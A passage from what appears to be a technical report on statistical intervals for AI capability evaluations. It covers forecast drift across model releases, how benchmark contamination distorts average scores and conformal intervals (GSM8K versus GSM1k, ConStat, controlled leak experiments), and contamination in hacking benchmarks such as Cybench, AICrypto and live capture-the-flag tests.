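The long-run guarantee needs no exchangeability. Once αₜ falls below zero, the method returns an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so αₜ can never fall below −γ. Adding up the updates over T results then shows that the share of misses is at most

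α + (α₁ + γ)/(γT).

If αₜ starts at 0.10, this limit is 0.10 + 21/T. It exceeds 100% for the first 23 results, so all 23 intervals could miss without breaking the guarantee. The limit falls to 15% after 420 results. AgentPulse produces that many hourly ratings for one agent in under three weeks, but a developer that releases six models a year would need 70 years.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock-market volatility, calibrating on the previous 1,250 trading days. It kept coverage near 90% for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, through the 2008 financial crisis, while a method with a fixed α did not. A larger step size γ would react faster when there are fewer data, but it could soon make the intervals useless. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row push αₜ below zero, and the intervals for the next seven results all run from 0 to 100%.

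A guarantee about long-run frequency also doesn't limit which results the method misses. If nine releases in ten are minor updates and the tenth is a large advance, the intervals can cover every minor update, miss every large advance and still meet a 90% target. In AgentPulse, the intervals widened by 35% in the six hours after a new release of Windsurf, a coding tool, and took 48 hours to narrow again. A developer needs the wider interval before deciding whether to release a model.

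### Drift in the forecast errors

If successive models were exchangeable, their forecast errors would show no trend over time, which is easy to check. For example, five distinct errors would have only a 1 in 120 chance of rising steadily, because all 120 possible orders would be equally likely.

Measurements of hacking ability suggest that the errors do drift. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months (a factor of 2.8 per year), and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (a factor of 5.9 per year). Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. The February estimate had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model was left out, so a trend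 can look stable in the existing data and still fail to predict the next model's performance.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Anthropic found a similar speedup in its own index of general capability, where recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the data, though it acknowledged that the trend line had few points. When progress speeds up, a forecast from earlier models understates the capability of the next one.

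Better tools and larger budgets have the same effect. Pimpale and colleagues used a simple set-up in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public set-up for that model reached 62.2%. AISI limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and it finds that recent models gain the most from higher limits. Errors measured under the limit would therefore be too small for a new model running without it.

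Other changes make forecasts too high. A straight-line trend eventually predicts scores above 100%, or above the lower maximum that faulty questions impose. Developers' own scores may also be optimistic, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos note, so a forecaster who calibrates on them will tend to overestimate the score on an independent test.

Contamination can bias the forecast in either direction. A public benchmark has had more time to enter the training data of later models, so the benefit from exposure may grow with each release. Suppose unexposed models score 20 points higher on a public hacking test than on a private one, and a new model would score 60% on the public test and 40% on the private one without exposure. Its training data includes some of the public solutions, which adds 8 points, so it scores 68% on the public test.

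An evaluator who forecasts the private score from the public one gets 48%, which overstates the model's ability by 8 points. Forecasting the public score from the private one gives 60%, which is below the published 68% but a better guide to performance on new challenges. If the evaluator then refits the forecast to the published scores, the growing exposure becomes part of the trend, and later forecasts also overstate ability.

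Contamination leads to false reassurance when a new model has had less exposure to the test than earlier models. Suppose the earlier models had all seen the public test and scored an average of 28 points higher on it than on the private test. The developer then removes the public test from the new model's training data. The new model scores 60% on the public test, so its forecast private score is 32%, although it can achieve 40%. If exposure had added the same amount to every model's public score, old and new, the models would have remained exchangeable and the interval would have been valid for the private score.

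Statisticians can sometimes correct for drift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. Gibbs and Candès explain that this requires that the relation between X and Y stay the same and that statisticians accurately estimate how the distribution of X has changed. Reweighting can't help with a model stronger than all earlier ones, because no calibration case resembles it.

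### Running a random part of the test

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) measures how forecasts get worse when the new models are stronger than the old ones. It compares methods that run a new model on a tenth of a benchmark's questions and use old models' results to predict its full score. When the old models came from the bottom half or bottom 70% of the ranking and the new ones from the top 30%, all but one of the methods did worse than the plain average on a random tenth of the questions. The remaining method, which resembles prediction-powered inference, was not clearly better than the plain average. When the old and new models were alike, that method and the plain average both did much worse than the other methods.

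For a frontier model, running a random sample of the tasks therefore looks safer than relying on earlier models. Random sampling makes the completed tasks exchangeable with the remaining ones, however unusual the model is, so the batch calculation used for the Virology Capabilities Test gives an interval for the model's score on the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the model fails all 20 in a random sample. If it would solve 13 of the 100, the chance of drawing none of them would be 4.4%. With 12 such tasks, the chance would be 5.7%. The evaluator can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the model would solve at most 12 of the other 80.

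## Grade-school mathematics with a fresh copy of the test: how much coverage contamination destroys

Testing a model on a random sample of a benchmark's tasks gives a valid interval for its score on the rest, even if the model saw every task in training. The interval applies only to that benchmark, and the model may do worse on new tasks of the same kind. Measuring the difference requires new tasks that closely match the old ones. Such tasks exist for a test of school arithmetic, which doesn't measure dangerous capabilities but does show how large the error can be.

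### A matched copy of GSM8K

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Each takes a few steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to solve. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%, and the problems had been on the public web for three years.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on a newly written counterpart, GSM1k. The data company Scale AI had people write the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took that many. Other people then reviewed the problems and solved them without seeing the intended answers. Of 2,108 candidates, 1,419 passed the solving check and 1,375 passed a final audit.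 Zhang and colleagues dropped another 170 so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

They checked in three ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two older language models that could not have trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both tests. These checks would reveal a large difference in difficulty but could miss a small one. With 14 people, the difference between 4.07 and 4.36 is smaller than its standard error.

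To keep the new problems fresh, Zhang and colleagues did not publish them with the paper. They also set some finished problems aside, in case the others leaked through the companies whose models they tested.

### Which models did worse on the new problems

Scores dropped by up to about 8 percentage points from GSM8K to GSM1k. Almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did better on GSM8K. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop.

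A small gap in one model's scores is weak evidence of contamination. GSM8K's public test set has 1,319 problems, so for a model that scores around 60%, the difference between the two tests has a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points from sampling alone. A 3-point gap could therefore be due to chance, while an 8-point gap is well outside the margin. A consistent pattern across a family of models is more convincing, although it could still come partly from a small difference between the tests.

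Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models had no gap. Their developers may have removed test problems from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems anyway. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, which favours the second explanation, since the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If so, the result is weak evidence that contamination would matter little on harder tests. A model that can already solve 95% of the problems can gain at most 5 points from memorising all of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where the best scores are between 50% and 60%, exposure could add far more.

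A gap also doesn't mean that a model can only repeat memorized answers. Phi-2 did 6 points worse on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

To test whether memorisation explains the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would be a stronger link.) But Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained with feedback on its reasoning steps, had one of the largest gaps without assigning the test text an especially high probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their training data included a few GSM8K problems, according to their developers. Developers can also inflate a score without leaking any test problems, by training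 on similar data or by releasing whichever version of a model scored best.

### ConStat: comparing a model's gap with other models' gaps

If a new test is slightly harder than the old one, every model will appear contaminated. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) criticise the GSM1k comparison for having no statistical test and suggest that small differences between the two problem sets could explain part of the score gaps. Their method uses reference models to correct for difficulty.

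ConStat runs about 20 reference models on the original benchmark and on a comparison benchmark. It fits a curve that matches scores by rank, so the median score on one benchmark corresponds to the median score on the other. The curve converts a new model's comparison score into an expected score on the original, and the estimated contamination is the actual score minus the expected one. In one example, a model scores 60% on an easy comparison test, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It scores 72% on the original, so the estimated contamination is 35 points. ConStat resamples both the reference models and the items to see whether chance could explain the difference.

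The comparison benchmark determines what kind of inflation ConStat can find. Rephrased items show whether a model's score depends on the exact wording, and new items of the same type show whether it depends on the original questions. A different benchmark for the same skill shows whether the model has adapted to one style of test.

Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned 70 models with varying amounts of exposure and kept the 61 whose training finished normally. ConStat detected 98% of the models that did better on exposed questions than on new ones. The training used only half of each benchmark, so the other half could be used to measure the true size of the effect. ConStat's estimates tracked it closely (r² = 0.94).

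Among public models, Mistral 7B scored 39% on GSM8K, about 8 points more than expected, with a 95% lower bound of 4.5 points on the excess. This agrees with the GSM1k comparison, although ConStat used new problems written by GPT-4 Turbo. The results for Phi agree less well. ConStat found no significant inflation in the Phi models when it compared GSM8K with the synthetic problems, but it estimated 39 points of inflation for Phi-2 when it used MathQA, a multiple-choice test. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute much of that estimate to the format, because the model could not write out its reasoning on MathQA, so a test in a different style is a poor substitute for a matched copy.

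A conformal calculation could replace ConStat's resampling. If a clean new model were exchangeable with 20 clean reference models, its gap would be the largest of the 21 with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. An evaluator who flagged any model whose gap exceeded all 20 would therefore wrongly flag fewer than 5% of clean models, whatever the distribution of gaps. The difficulty curve would have to come from other models, to keep the predictor separate from the calibration data.

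Both versions measure inflation relative to the reference models. If every reference model had gained 10 points from exposure, the estimated inflation for a new model with the same gain would be zero.

### Experiments that control the exposure

Finding a test question in the training data does not show how much that exposure raised the score, since a model may learn nothing from a question it has seen. *LeakScale* (2026) therefore treats exposure as an intervention, like a dose in a medical trial, and measures how the score changes. Several recent experiments take this approach.

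Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped close to the maximum at about 100. When the problems were reworded or had different numbers, every model's score fell to the baseline. Making the models' word choices more random also removed most of the gain, because one wrong word could stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution.

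Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, found the opposite for rewording. They fine-tuned four existing models on the public wording of 100 questions, using four random seeds for each experiment. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points compared with unleaked questions, and accuracy on paraphrases the models had never seen rose by 19 points. An auditor who compares original questions with paraphrases would therefore miss about three-quarters of the gain (95% interval: 50% to 113%).

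The difference between the two experiments may come from the models' starting ability. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had 344 million parameters and could solve almost no competition problems, so it could only repeat solutions it had memorized. A model that already knows some arithmetic may learn the method from a leaked solution and apply it to a reworded question. Current frontier models are more like this second kind, so rewording a leaked dangerous-capability test would probably not restore an accurate score.

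Exposure can also help with questions that never leaked. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained two small models on half of a set of 120 questions. The exposed half ended up only 1.8 points ahead of the other half in one model and 0.5 points behind in the other, because any benefit spread over the whole set. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports a similar effect from rewritten versions of test items. Such duplicates were common in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, although its developers had tried to filter them out. Training on duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning test, by up to 22 points, while a control benchmark stayed flat. A fresh copy in the same style could therefore also overstate a model's wider ability, since the model may have learned the style.

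The size of the effect varies widely. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose training included three repetitions of six benchmarks. The model scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained on a similar amount of clean data. The gain was 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another.

These experiments do not show how contaminated public models are. Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on GSM8K and ARC, a science test, and found no clear advantage for the published wording. But their leak experiment shows that such an audit could miss most of the effect. Public models are still being exposed to test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, on 20 benchmarks. When given a few sample items,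 some of the models wrote out other complete test questions with their answer options and answers.

### Four combinations of exposure

Whether an interval remains valid under contamination depends on which items the model has seen. The table covers two ways an evaluator can use results on a calibration set to predict results on new items. In the first, the model estimates a number for each item, such as a laboratory measurement, and a conformal interval around the estimate should contain the true number. These estimates are more accurate for items the model has seen. In the second, the evaluator uses the model's score on the calibration items to predict its score on a new batch.

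| Calibration items | New items | Interval around one estimate | Predicted score on the new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | Unexposed | Valid | Valid |
| Exposed | Equally exposed | Valid for this benchmark | Valid for this benchmark |
| Exposed | Unexposed | Too narrow | Too high |
| Unexposed | Exposed | Wider than necessary | Too low |

The second row is the easiest to misread because its interval is valid for the benchmark but wrong for the capability. If each item independently had the same 20% chance of leaking, every result would come from the same mixture of exposed and unexposed performance, so the results would be exchangeable. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that conformal coverage holds for new cases from the contaminated mixture but may fail for clean ones. Checking coverage on random halves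 of GSM8K would therefore not reveal the problem, as with the SummEval ratings.

Suppose a model scores 70% on GSM8K's 1,319 problems and 62% on GSM1k's 1,205. The 95% prediction interval computed from the GSM8K score alone runs from about 66% to 74% for a batch of 1,205 similar problems, and the GSM1k score falls below it. Predicting GSM8K from the GSM1k score alone gives an interval of about 58% to 66%, and the actual score of 70% is above it. Either miss is evidence that the two sets of results are not exchangeable.

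Equal exposure requires a random split. If older questions have had more time to leak, the third row applies when an evaluator calibrates on the older half and predicts the newer half.

### The bias in an average score

Contamination does the most damage to a confidence interval for generalized accuracy. Let ε be the contamination fraction, a₀ the model's accuracy on unexposed items and a₁ its accuracy on exposed items. If the exposed items are otherwise typical, the expected score is

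(1 − ε)a₀ + εa₁,

which exceeds the true accuracy a₀ by ε(a₁ − a₀).

Suppose a model's true accuracy on virology questions is 40%, but it answers 90% of leaked questions correctly. If 20% of a 322-question test has leaked, the expected score is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%, a bias of 10 points. The usual 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either side of the score, so it contains 40% only if the model scores about 45% or less. The model would need to get at most 146 answers right when the expected number is 161. The probability of this is about 5%, so the interval's actual coverage is about 5% instead of the nominal 95%.

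Adding items makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

| Items | Approximate margin | Actual coverage of the true 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points | 82% |
| 100 | 10 points | 46% |
| 322 | 5.5 points | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | Less than 0.001% |

Using Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding instead would not solve the problem, because their guarantees concern the expected score, which is 50%.

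Coverage falls even with much less exposure. With 322 questions, a bias of one standard error, or 2.8 points, reduces coverage from 95% to about 83%. If leaking a question raises the model's chance of answering it correctly by 50 percentage points, 18 leaked questions are enough to cause that bias. In the real comparison, Phi-2's drop of 6 points is more than four standard errors of a GSM8K score. If 6 points is its true inflation, a 95% interval computed from GSM8K would contain its accuracy on new problems less than 1% of the time.

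The interval errs upward. Its upper end is nearly always above 40%, so this kind of bias does not falsely reassure a developer who uses only an upper bound to rule out a capability. The lower end is unreliable and could lead a developer to conclude that a model has passed a threshold when it has not.

### The loss of coverage in a conformal interval

For a conformal interval around a single estimate, the same contamination fraction does much less damage. Suppose the model has memorised a fraction ε of the calibration items and makes no error on them, while the new item is unexposed. Let F(q) be the share of unexposed items with an error of at most q. In a large calibration set, the method chooses q so that a share 1 − α of all the errors, including the zeros, is at most q:

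ε + (1 − ε)F(q) = 1 − α.

Rearranging gives the share of unexposed items that the interval misses:

1 − F(q) = α/(1 − ε).

The memorised items all fall inside the interval, so every permitted miss must come from the unexposed ones. With a target of 95% and 20% of the calibration items exposed (ε = 20%), the interval misses 6.25% of new items instead of 5%. The miss rate rises to 10% when half are exposed, as with the earlier judge that had memorised half its expert grades, and to 50% when 90% are exposed. Once ε reaches 1 − α, here 95%, q is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

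The formula also works for small calibration sets. With 19 calibration errors and a 95% target, the interval uses the largest error, which is zero only if every item is memorised. If each item has a 20% chance of exposure, the new error exceeds all 19 with probability 1/(20 × 0.8), again 6.25%.

So a leak that reduces the coverage of an interval for the average from 95% to 5% reduces the coverage of a conformal interval from 95% to 93.75%. A conformal interval must be wide enough for the error on a single item, so it does not shrink towards zero as calibration data are added. Its width also depends on the errors near the top of the ranked list. Memorised items add zeros at the bottom, which shift the ranking near the top only slightly, whereas every memorised item raises an average. The evaluator cannot get the same protection for the mean by averaging the item intervals, because that method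 fails even without contamination.

Exposure can also widen a conformal interval when the predictor forecasts whether the model will succeed and the model does unexpectedly well on leaked items. Suppose a model can solve 3% of hacking tasks. Predicting "fail" for every task is wrong only 3% of the time, so the 95% prediction set is {fail}. If 5% of the tasks leak and the model solves 90% of those, its overall success rate rises to 7.35% and the set becomes {succeed, fail}. This set still covers the result on an unexposed task but gives the evaluator no information.

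Clarkson and colleagues prove that coverage on clean cases stays at or above its target whenever contaminated errors tend to be larger than clean ones. Smaller contaminated errors can reduce coverage. In *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) show that errors of exactly zero shrink the interval the most and very large errors widen it the most. Perfect memorisation is therefore the worst case for coverage. Very large errors can widen the interval without limit once ε reaches α. If the clean errors are normally distributed and the target is 95%, replacing 4% of them with huge errors makes the interval about 31% wider, and replacing 5% can make it arbitrarily wide. Memorising 20% of the items makes it only about 5% narrower.

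### A bound for data that are not exchangeable

The formula α/(1 − ε) applies to one kind of failure. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that holds for any joint distribution of the data. The bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any one event. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

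Let R be the list of all n + 1 errors, with the new item's error last, and let Rⁱ be the same list with the i-th error and the last one swapped. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) × Σ d(R, Rⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance and the sum runs over the n calibration items. If the data are exchangeable, swapping changes nothing, every distance is zero, and the usual guarantee returns.

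The proof extends the ranking argument. In any list of n + 1 errors, at most a share α can be large enough to count as misses. If the new error were equally likely to be in any position, it would be a miss with probability at most α. Swapping the new error with the i-th error changes the probability of a miss by at most d(R, Rⁱ), and averaging over all positions gives the bound.

For independent items, each distance is at most 2d₁ − d₁², where d₁ is the distance between the error distributions of one calibration item and the new item. In the example with 20% of the calibration items memorised, d₁ is 0.2, so coverage could fall by up to 36 percentage points. The table compares the coverage that different results guarantee in this case.

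| Result | Guaranteed coverage | What the figure requires |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation bound | 59% | Independent items |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound | 75% | Independent items from one mixture |
| Formula α/(1 − ε) | 93.75% | Independent items, and an unexposed new item |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. Clarkson and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is at most ε times this distance. The distance is 1 here because the memorised errors are all zero and the others are not. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) also derives bounds from this distance and notes that they are generally tighter than those from total variation. Barber and colleagues prove the formula in the last row as a separate theorem. If the data are independent and each calibration item is corrupted with probability at most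 ε, the miss rate is at most α/(1 − ε), whatever the corrupted items look like.

The total variation bound is therefore much too pessimistic for memorised calibration items, but it also applies in cases where the formula does not. For example, if the calibration items are unexposed but 20% of the new items have leaked, the formula fails because the new item no longer comes from the clean distribution. If the errors on leaked items all fall outside the interval, as they might when the predictor forecasts failure, coverage is 0.8 × 95% = 76%, far below 93.75%.

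Total variation also helps explain why contamination damages an interval for an average much more than a conformal interval for a single item. The distance between a 40% and a 50% chance of success is 0.1 for one item, but about 0.93 for the total score on 322 items, so inflation that is nearly undetectable in one answer is usually clear in the total. The conformal bound compares lists that differ by one swap, while an interval for a mean relies on the whole list being clean.

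The bound is hard to use as a numerical correction. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that estimating a total variation distance is impractical without knowing the two distributions' densities. An evaluator with suspect items has even less information, because the clean distribution is unknown.

### Correcting for an assumed contamination fraction

An evaluator who knows that at most a fraction ε of the calibration items is exposed can use the last formula to correct for it, by running the conformal method with an error rate of α(1 − ε) instead of α. With ε = 20% and a 95% target, the working error rate is 4%, and the interval misses at most 0.04/0.8 = 5% of unexposed items. The smallest usable calibration set grows from 19 errors to 24, or to 39 for ε = 50%. Zhang, Zhang and He show that no larger error rate is safe for every distribution, even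 with unlimited calibration data.

The repair works only if the assumed contamination fraction is large enough. If the evaluator assumes 20% and the true figure is 50%, the interval misses up to 8% of new items. The evaluator cannot determine the fraction from the scores alone. A 50% score could come from a clean model with 50% accuracy, or from a model with 40% accuracy and the leak described above. Even with a fresh copy of the test, the evaluator can measure only the product of the contamination fraction and the gain per leaked item. An 8-point gap could mean that 16% of the items leaked and each gained 50 points, or that 80% leaked and each gained 10.

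A developer can search its own training data, which an outside evaluator usually cannot do, but the Olmo 3 results suggest that even a careful search misses reworded copies. When leaked items also improve performance on items that never leaked, it is unclear which items ε should include. If every item is partly exposed, ε is 100% and the working error rate is zero, so the interval is infinite.

An assumed fraction can also correct the interval for an average. If exposed items are typical and exposure never lowers accuracy, a₁ lies between a₀ and 100%. With an expected score s, the true accuracy a₀ must then lie between

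(s − ε)/(1 − ε) and s.

For a score of 50% and ε of at most 20%, this range is 37.5% to 50%. Allowing for a sampling margin of 5.5 points on either side of the score widens it to about 31% to 55%, which contains the true 40%. Unlike the uncorrected interval, this one keeps its coverage as the test grows, but it can never be narrower than 12.5 points because adding items reduces only the sampling error, not the uncertainty about exposure.

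*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which marks every leaked item wrong but still counts it in the total. In the example this gives 0.8 × 40% = 32%, which is too low, because the model could have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. This may be a reasonable penalty for developers on a leaderboard, but for a dangerous capability, underestimating the model is the more serious error. Dividing the correct answers on unleaked items by the number of unleaked items gives 40%, which is a fair estimate if the leaked items were typical and exposure did not help with the rest.

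### Why reweighting does not remove exposure

Weighted conformal prediction can sometimes correct for drift between old and new models by reweighting the calibration cases. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Aaditya Ramdas introduced it in 2019 for covariate shift, in which the distribution of X changes but that of Y given X stays the same. Each calibration case's weight is how common its X is among new cases, divided by how common it is in the calibration set. If 50% of calibration items and 80% of new items are hard, each hard calibration item gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each easy one gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

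Exposure violates the condition on Y. Suppose two questions are equally difficult and on the same topic, but only one has leaked. The model has a 90% chance of answering the leaked question correctly and a 40% chance on the other. Weighting by difficulty and topic gives both questions the same weight, so the leaked one distorts the interval as much as it did before weighting.

The evaluator could make the condition hold again by including exposure in X, but would have to know which items leaked. If the new items are all unexposed, every leaked calibration item gets a weight of zero, which amounts to deleting it.

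In Barber and colleagues' own version, the evaluator fixes the weights before seeing the data, giving less trustworthy items lower weights, and needs only a rough idea of where the contamination lies. Suppose an evaluator has 50 freshly written items and 200 older ones, and about 40% of the older ones may have leaked. If all 250 count equally, the average contamination fraction is 32% and the miss rate could reach 7.4% at a 95% coverage target. If each older item gets a weight of 0.1, the older items count as 20 in total, the weighted fraction falls to 11.4%, and the miss rate is at most 5.6%. Using only the 50 fresh items would keep it at 5%, but with fewer items the realised coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

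The weights must add up to at least 19 for a finite 95% interval, so an evaluator with only old, suspect items gains nothing by giving them all tiny weights. The evaluator has to write new items or identify old ones the model has not seen. When the training data are secret, identifying unseen items requires a statistical test.

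## Hacking challenges with published solutions: Cybench and its successors

Many tests of hacking ability use tasks from public competitions, whose solutions usually go online soon after the competitions end. Those solutions may be in a model's training data, and a model with internet access can also look them up during the test.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and Cybench

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, teams attack deliberately vulnerable software, or analyse files and encrypted data, to recover a secret string called the flag. One task from a 2022 competition in Hong Kong uses a website protected by a password and a one-time code. The supplied files reveal the password, and a programming error lets an attacker bypass the one-time code. A program grades each answer by comparing the submitted string with the flag.

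A model that has memorised a flag or found it online gets full credit without doing any hacking, which makes exposure unusually helpful. Organisers and competitors often publish write-ups that explain how to solve a task and sometimes include the flag.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The tasks are recent to limit overlap with training data, and nearly half came out after December 2023, when the training data ended for all but one of the eight models tested. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

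Choosing recent tasks protects a benchmark from contamination only for a while. All 40 Cybench tasks are now at least two years old, and current models' training data may include the write-ups. Zhang, Perry and colleagues cite an earlier case from a university competition, where Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored nothing on the 2023 finals, held after its training data ended. This suggests that the model had seen the 2022 tasks in training, although the 2023 tasks may also have been harder.

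Models now solve nearly all of Cybench. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model solved all 35 of the tasks it was tested on, on every attempt. Anthropic left out the other five tasks because of infrastructure constraints, and it no longer considers the benchmark informative about leading models. Even with a perfect result on 35 tasks, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the success rate for similar tasks is 90%.

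Claude Opus 4.6 also scores 100% in the same comparison, although Anthropic had reported 93% on 37 tasks in February 2026. Removing two tasks that the model never solved would raise that score only to about 98%, so Anthropic must have changed the selection of tasks in some other way or changed how it ran them.

Exposure to published solutions could account for some of the rise in Cybench scores from 17.5% to 100%, but the scores alone can't show how much. Much of the improvement is probably real, since models have also improved quickly on the UK AI Security Institute's own hacking tests.

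Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 reports four other hacking tests (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym) and leaves Cybench out. Another successor, CyberGym, has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known vulnerability in open-source software. Having so many tasks greatly reduces the sampling error, but the vulnerabilities are already public, so exposure could still bias the scores. A commentary on Opus 4.6, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, points out that Anthropic had no formal capability threshold for hacking. Without one, even an accurate score and interval would not determine what the company should do.

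### Challenges with and without official solutions

One way to look for training-time contamination is to compare models' scores on tasks with and without solutions online. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 150 cryptography CTF challenges, 137 of them from 2023 or later. Official solutions were online for 85 challenges but not for the other 65. Each of 17 models had three attempts at each challenge, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table shows results for five of the models.

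| Model | Solved, official solution online | Solved, no official solution online |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 of 85 (47.1%) | 44 of 65 (67.7%) |
| o3-high | 40 of 85 (47.1%) | 41 of 65 (63.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 of 85 (25.9%) | 25 of 65 (38.5%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 19 of 65 (29.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 of 85 (10.6%) | 9 of 65 (13.8%) |

All 17 models did worse on the challenges with official solutions. (The paper gives DeepSeek-V3 the same percentage in both columns, but 9 of 65 is 13.8%.) Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the scores.

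That conclusion assumes the two groups are equally difficult, and they probably aren't. Suppose the 150 challenges were exchangeable, so that having an official solution was unrelated to difficulty and had no effect on the models. The 84 that Gemini solved would then be spread at random over the two groups, and 44 or more would fall among the 65 without official solutions only about 1% of the time. Seeing a solution is unlikely to make a model worse at a challenge, so the more likely explanation is that the 85 with official solutions are harder. Organisers might, for example, be more willing to write up their hardest challenges.

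A difference in difficulty can hide a benefit from exposure. Gemini's 20.6-point deficit could mean that the first group is 20.6 points harder and exposure adds nothing, or that the group is 35.6 points harder and exposure adds 15. The result shows only that any benefit was smaller than the difference in difficulty.

The agreement among the 17 models adds little evidence, because they all attempted the same challenges. If the 85 happen to be harder, nearly every model will do worse on them. The comparison group may also have been exposed, since competitors publish their own write-ups of challenges that have no official solution.

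A stronger test would include models trained before the official solutions appeared. The gap in their scores would reflect only the difference in difficulty, much as it does for ConStat's reference models. If later models had a smaller deficit on the 85 challenges, after allowing for their greater general ability, exposure to the solutions would be a likely reason.

### Testing on live competitions

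Another approach is to test models on a live competition, before its solutions are public. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) built software that enters several AI agents in such a competition under one team account. Each agent sees only its own progress, so one agent's success reveals nothing to the others. The software passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge, which limits the effect on the human contest.

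GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted challenges from five live hacking competitions in July and August 2025. Each model ran in two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with up to three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt. The six combinations of model and program solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges. They averaged 14.4% on 180 older challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which draws on competitions from 2017 to 2023.

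The best combination, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, solved 35 of the 180 old challenges and 9.66% of the 176 live ones, or 17. If the old and live challenges were exchangeable, the batch calculation used for the Virology Capabilities Test would predict that it solves about 20 or more of the live ones. The actual result is just below that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

The remaining explanations for the drop are exposure and difficulty. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions' weights on CTFtime, a website that ranks teams. These weights, which partly reflect difficulty, averaged 39.6 for the live competitions and 31.6 for the old ones, so the live challenges may have been somewhat harder. That would explain some of the drop, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. Five competitions is also a small sample, and challenges from the same organisers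 may be similarly hard, so the calculation above understates the uncertainty.

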